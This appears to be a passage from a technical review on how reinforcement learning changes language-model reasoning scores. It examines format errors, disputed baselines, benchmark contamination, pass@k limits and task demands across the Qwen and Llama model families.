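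In Qin and colleagues' own small-scale simulation, the model had to work out a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then carry it out. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems the model could solve under some conditions. The gain was larger when the researchers removed misleading clues, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as much training data. The coverage wall is therefore better understood as specific to particular models and data than as a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

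### Building the repertoire by hand

An experimenter who teaches a model the strategies knows which ones it has and can measure each separately. A simple program can recognize a forward or backward solution, whereas Qin and colleagues had to rely on a language model to judge plans. Training one model per strategy also avoids the uncertainty about whether a model will follow an instruction or hint.

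But the experimenter then also decides how much the model can gain from better selection. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed model used each strategy half the time and could hardly use the unsuitable one on long problems. If it had started by picking the better strategy 90% of the time, better selection could have added only about 6 points instead of 29 without any improvement in execution, by the same estimates as above. Selection accounted for most of this model's improvement, but that is weak evidence of its share in a model trained on ordinary text.

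The strategies are also much neater than natural ones. The model learned two fixed layouts from 2,048 examples, repeated up to 20 times. An ordinary mathematical solution may contain two lines of backward reasoning, then a special case, then a return to the original equation, so a grader has to decide whether it uses one strategy or three.

Intermediate designs could keep some of the control while using less artificial strategies. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, where a program can sort solutions by the order in which they combine the numbers. Their models learned to combine two small results, as in (a + b) × (c − d), before they learned long chains where each operation depends on the last. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After training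 on pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems. The researchers did not teach the model its strategies, so they could not tell whether it had learned to combine skills or had become more reliable at each problem. If a model solves each problem in a chain with the same independent probability, raising that probability from 74% to 89% would produce the whole gain.

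## Measurement errors that affect every design

The experiments described so far all rely on accuracy scores, usually comparing a base model's score before and after some intervention. If measurement error makes the first score too low, an intervention that only corrects the error will seem to have improved the model's performance. This can happen with an instruction, a hint, a prefilled opening or a borrowed token, so agreement between several designs does not rule it out.

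### Marks lost for format

A program that grades mathematics usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A base model may solve a problem but leave out the box, or answer correctly and then continue with an invented second question until it reaches the length limit. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, but the program can read only 60% of its answers, with the same rate for correct and incorrect ones. The model then scores 42%. An intervention that makes 95% of the answers readable raises the score to 66.5% without improving the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also makes more answers readable, because an unreadable answer earns no reward.

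The text around the question can matter even more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared several prompt templates on two Qwen2.5-Math base models. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering. The Qwen template is a chat format with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box.

| Text around the question | 7B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, average of five tests |
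|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen template | 50.6% | 33.0% | 24.2% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 50.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 69.0% | 61.8% | 33.1% |

A model that scores 69% on mathematics questions with no template still has some mathematical ability when it scores zero with another layout. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the most familiar layout.

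They then applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the two templates and with none. Given suitable training problems, all three versions reached an average accuracy of about 40%. Training appears to add 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. The researchers conclude that a badly matched template destroys ability that training then rebuilds. With the Qwen template, training on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests, which is hard to explain as the model learning new mathematics.

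No single prompt layout is fair to every model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered questions more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template. An experimenter can choose a layout for each model by counting how often the model tries to answer, which requires no answer key. The base model in its best plain layout is then the right point of comparison for any other intervention.

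### Disputed baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and argued that most of them understated how well the models scored before training. In some cases, a properly tested base model did better than the trained model. The causes they list include wrong formats, poor extraction of answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures and limits on answer length.

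*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reported a baseline of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while a standardized evaluation gave 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding only the format from 16.4 to 1.5.

The correction lowers the recovery rate of the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" from 52% to about 1%. With that sentence, the model scored 64.4%, almost exactly its score in the standardized evaluation, which named no strategy. Similarly, the model scored 68.8% with the dummy Latin prompt and 69.0% with no template, which supports the idea that the Latin mainly replaced a layout that had lowered the model's score.

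These corrections may go too far, because a better test could also raise the scores of the trained model and of the model given the Python sentence. If it added 15 points to every score, the original gains would be unchanged. Only testing all the models in the same improved setting can settle this. Chandak and colleagues call on researchers to release their trained models and individual answers.

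In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that different prompts make baselines hard to compare, but reported that its findings held across several prompts. The scores it had measured with two other groups' prompts were also close to the critics' figure.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* was also among the seven. It reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, but the untrained model scores 61.8% when no template is used. A later version of the paper attributes only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained to anything beyond format correction. For the average across six tests, the figure is 7.0 of 18.1 points.

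Other results in the study fit this correction. Training with no reward for answers, which only pushed the model to spread its probabilities more evenly, raised its MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. The version of the model that already followed instructions gained 1.2 points from training on the single problem and 2.2 from training on about 1,200 problems. The numerical precision of the stored parameters also affected the score, and the untrained model scored 36.0% in one format and 39.6% in another.

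A gain from better formatting can still show that the base model had the mathematical skill. But it isn't evidence about a particular strategy, such as writing code, and it makes training look more powerful than it was. To separate formatting gains from other gains, an experimenter can report the share of readable answers in each condition and include an intervention that repairs only the format. Placebo instructions in prompting experiments serve a similar purpose.

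### Remembered answers

A correct answer may also come from memory. If the training data included a test problem and its solution (*contamination*), a cue can make the model recall the answer. In an experiment, this looks the same as the cue getting the model to use a skill it already had.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for memorization by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest for only 3.8%. Completing a question from memory doesn't show that Qwen also remembered the answer, since it could then have solved the problem normally. But if most of its correct answers were to problems it had completed exactly, it solved nearly all of those, which is well above its usual accuracy on this test.

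Problems newer than the model provide a cleaner comparison. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The AIME result alone would be weak evidence, because AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH-500 and a small improvement in format or strategy may not be enough to solve them.

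Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it trained with misleading rewards. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while its perplexity on the full text of questions and answers rose. In Llama, both rose. On LiveMathBench, a problem set they consider free of contamination, both stayed high for Qwen.

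They also identified a group of layers that seemed to trigger the recall of answers. When they restored layers 18 to 20 of the trained model to their original state, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench problems, accuracy stayed at 70%.

Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This would also include problems on which the model had learned to format its answer or choose a better strategy. In the layer experiment, the base model already solved 78% of the MATH-500 problems counted as leaked, so it must have been able to solve many of them at least some of the time.

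A later, more selective test weakened the suspected memory mechanism only when a detector found signs of a leak in the model's internal activity on a problem. The test covered 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had learned to answer correctly. It intervened on 79 of them, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong, so at least some of the gain seems to depend on this mechanism. The other 109 answers stayed correct, perhaps because the model worked them out or because the memory is spread over more of the network.

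The detector never triggered on 100 LiveMathBench problems or the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so the software did nothing and accuracy necessarily stayed the same. Showing that the intervention does not harm real reasoning would require applying the same weakening to clean problems. An earlier experiment without the detector comes closer to this and found no systematic effect on the clean set.

These findings also matter for the many other experiments that use MATH-500. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. A high recovery rate for a Qwen model on MATH-500 is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same rate on new problems.

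The effect of random rewards may have explanations other than contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports similar gains in models from the Llama and QwQ families, and argues that the limit on each training update is too weak a signal to explain them. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues instead point to the training algorithm. In their test with two actions that had equal average rewards, training still came to favor whichever action had been more likely at the start. A strategy can therefore become more common during training without being better than the alternatives.

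The simplest control for contamination is to change the numbers. If the gambler ends with three coins instead of two, the pile held 38 coins at the start instead of 30. A model that works backward will get 38, while one that has memorized the original answer may still write 30. The experimenter can also show the model only the start of each test problem, as above, and leave out those it completes from memory.

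### What repeated sampling can prove

Some researchers test for a skill by sampling a base model many times instead of steering it toward a strategy. They argue that if at least one answer is correct, the model already had the ability. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues used this approach to question whether reinforcement learning gives models abilities that their base models lack. The trained models did better with a few tries per problem, but with many tries the base models caught up and often overtook them.

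The trouble is that many tries can turn a tiny chance of success into near certainty. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a pass@256 of

1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%.

A pass@k score alone is weak evidence that a model has a skill, because it does not show why correct answers are rare.

Lucky guesses can look like skill when a model gets many attempts at a question. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 256 guesses, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%. If the model can narrow the answer down to 50 equally likely numbers, that chance rises to more than 99%.

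Format errors also affect pass@k, mostly on hard problems. If a grading program can read only half of a model's correct answers, a 1% success rate is measured as 0.5%, and pass@256 falls from 92% to 72%. On a problem the model solves in one try out of five, the same fault barely changes pass@256.

There is also evidence that training can expand what a model solves over many tries. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of base models, found that pass@k rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and interpreted this as strong evidence that training does more than reorder existing answers. In the experiments on combining text functions, the trained model's lead grew with the number of tries. But with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems, the base and trained models were level at 256 tries. The outcome evidently depends on the model, the task and the training, so one experiment in which the base and trained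 models' pass@k curves cross cannot establish a general limit.

The experimenter could test this better by reading the reasoning behind the rare correct answers, or by using problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as those that require a proof a computer can check. The experimenter should also report the pass@k of a baseline that guesses from the model's common answers to similar problems. If the model does no better than this baseline, its correct answers are not evidence that it has a method for solving the problems.

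The way researchers estimate pass@k can introduce a smaller error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, use a standard formula that avoids it. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. With one correct answer in 16 samples, pass@4 comes to 25%. Treating 1/16 as the exact success rate would give 1 − (15/16)^4, or 23%, which is slightly too low on average.

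### The burden of the test itself

A test can require more than the skill it is supposed to measure. A child who understands a story may fail to answer a question about it because the question is confusing. Developmental psychologists call these extra challenges *task demands*. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

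In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The demanding version of the test required the model to write the answer, while the easier version only compared the probabilities it gave to the correct and tempting answers. The tests on patterns of digits used the same contrast. For grammar, the demanding version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the easier version compared the probabilities it gave to each sentence.

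The demanding versions generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for digit patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the one about the coat. It was nearly absent in the Pythia family of models. When Hu and Frank tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, the easier tests revealed its abilities earlier.

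The burden is heavier for weaker models, so it does not cancel out when researchers compare a base model with its trained version. Reinforcement learning may teach the model to handle the test, which then looks like better reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-32B scored 35 points lower on MATH-500 when asked to box its answer than when given the prompt used in its training. The intervention can also create a burden. In the hint experiments, even correct hints lowered the accuracy of base models.

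An easier version of a task is not always a better test. A model that prefers $1.50 to $3 might be unable to work out the price itself, and one that picks between two options at random is right half the time. Hu and Frank point out that another study found models better at writing answers than at choosing among difficult options. Choosing the right answer from a list is also weak evidence that a model can carry out a strategy, because it does not have to perform any of the steps.

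An experimenter can instead keep the task and remove only the extra demands, for example by accepting an answer anywhere in the text or by adding "The final answer is" after the model finishes its work. If this helps the base model much more than the trained model, part of the original gap between their scores came from those demands.

### Results from one family of models

Many of the most striking results come from Qwen models solving mathematics problems. *Mirage or Method?* examines how far these results apply to other models and tasks. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic problems with correct or random rewards. They also checked for contamination by giving the models the first 60% of each problem. Operation and Puzzle are two parts of KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

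| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Before training | After correct rewards | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | 0% | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, Puzzle | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, Operation | 0% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama, Puzzle | 0% | 2.0% | 15.6% | 0.8% |

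Random rewards helped both models on Operation, where neither showed any sign of contamination, but helped neither on Puzzle. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measure by pass@k. A weak cue can bring out a skill the model has, but an unfamiliar task requires correct rewards.

The Operation results are good evidence that random rewards can help without contamination. Contamination may still contribute to the gains on MATH-500, where Qwen could reproduce a fifth of the problems. Some of the gain on Operation may come from format, since rewarding only the format raised Qwen's score there by 10 points, compared with 26 for random rewards.

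Training on a single problem produced a similar pattern. With a mathematics problem chosen by the method of the original one-example study, Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 65.2%, while Llama's fell from 32.5% to 30.3%. Training on one logic puzzle could improve a model's performance on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

The comparison between families is not entirely fair, because the Qwen model was a base model and the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Llama therefore probably had less to gain from better formatting. Random rewards lowered Llama's MATH-500 score here, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports gains in that family. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings, and describes the cause of the gains as an open question.

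The difference between model families probably comes from their training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, which improved very little through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy further on mathematical text, and another on the same text and then on questions joined to their answers. Both copies then gained much more from reinforcement learning. Since all the copies came from the same model, its design cannot explain why these two gained more.

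Testing a second model family shows whether a result is general, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to respond to a cue. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not have learned to respond to that cue. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to match the models on problems that both can solve in a familiar format, and then compare how they respond to the cue.
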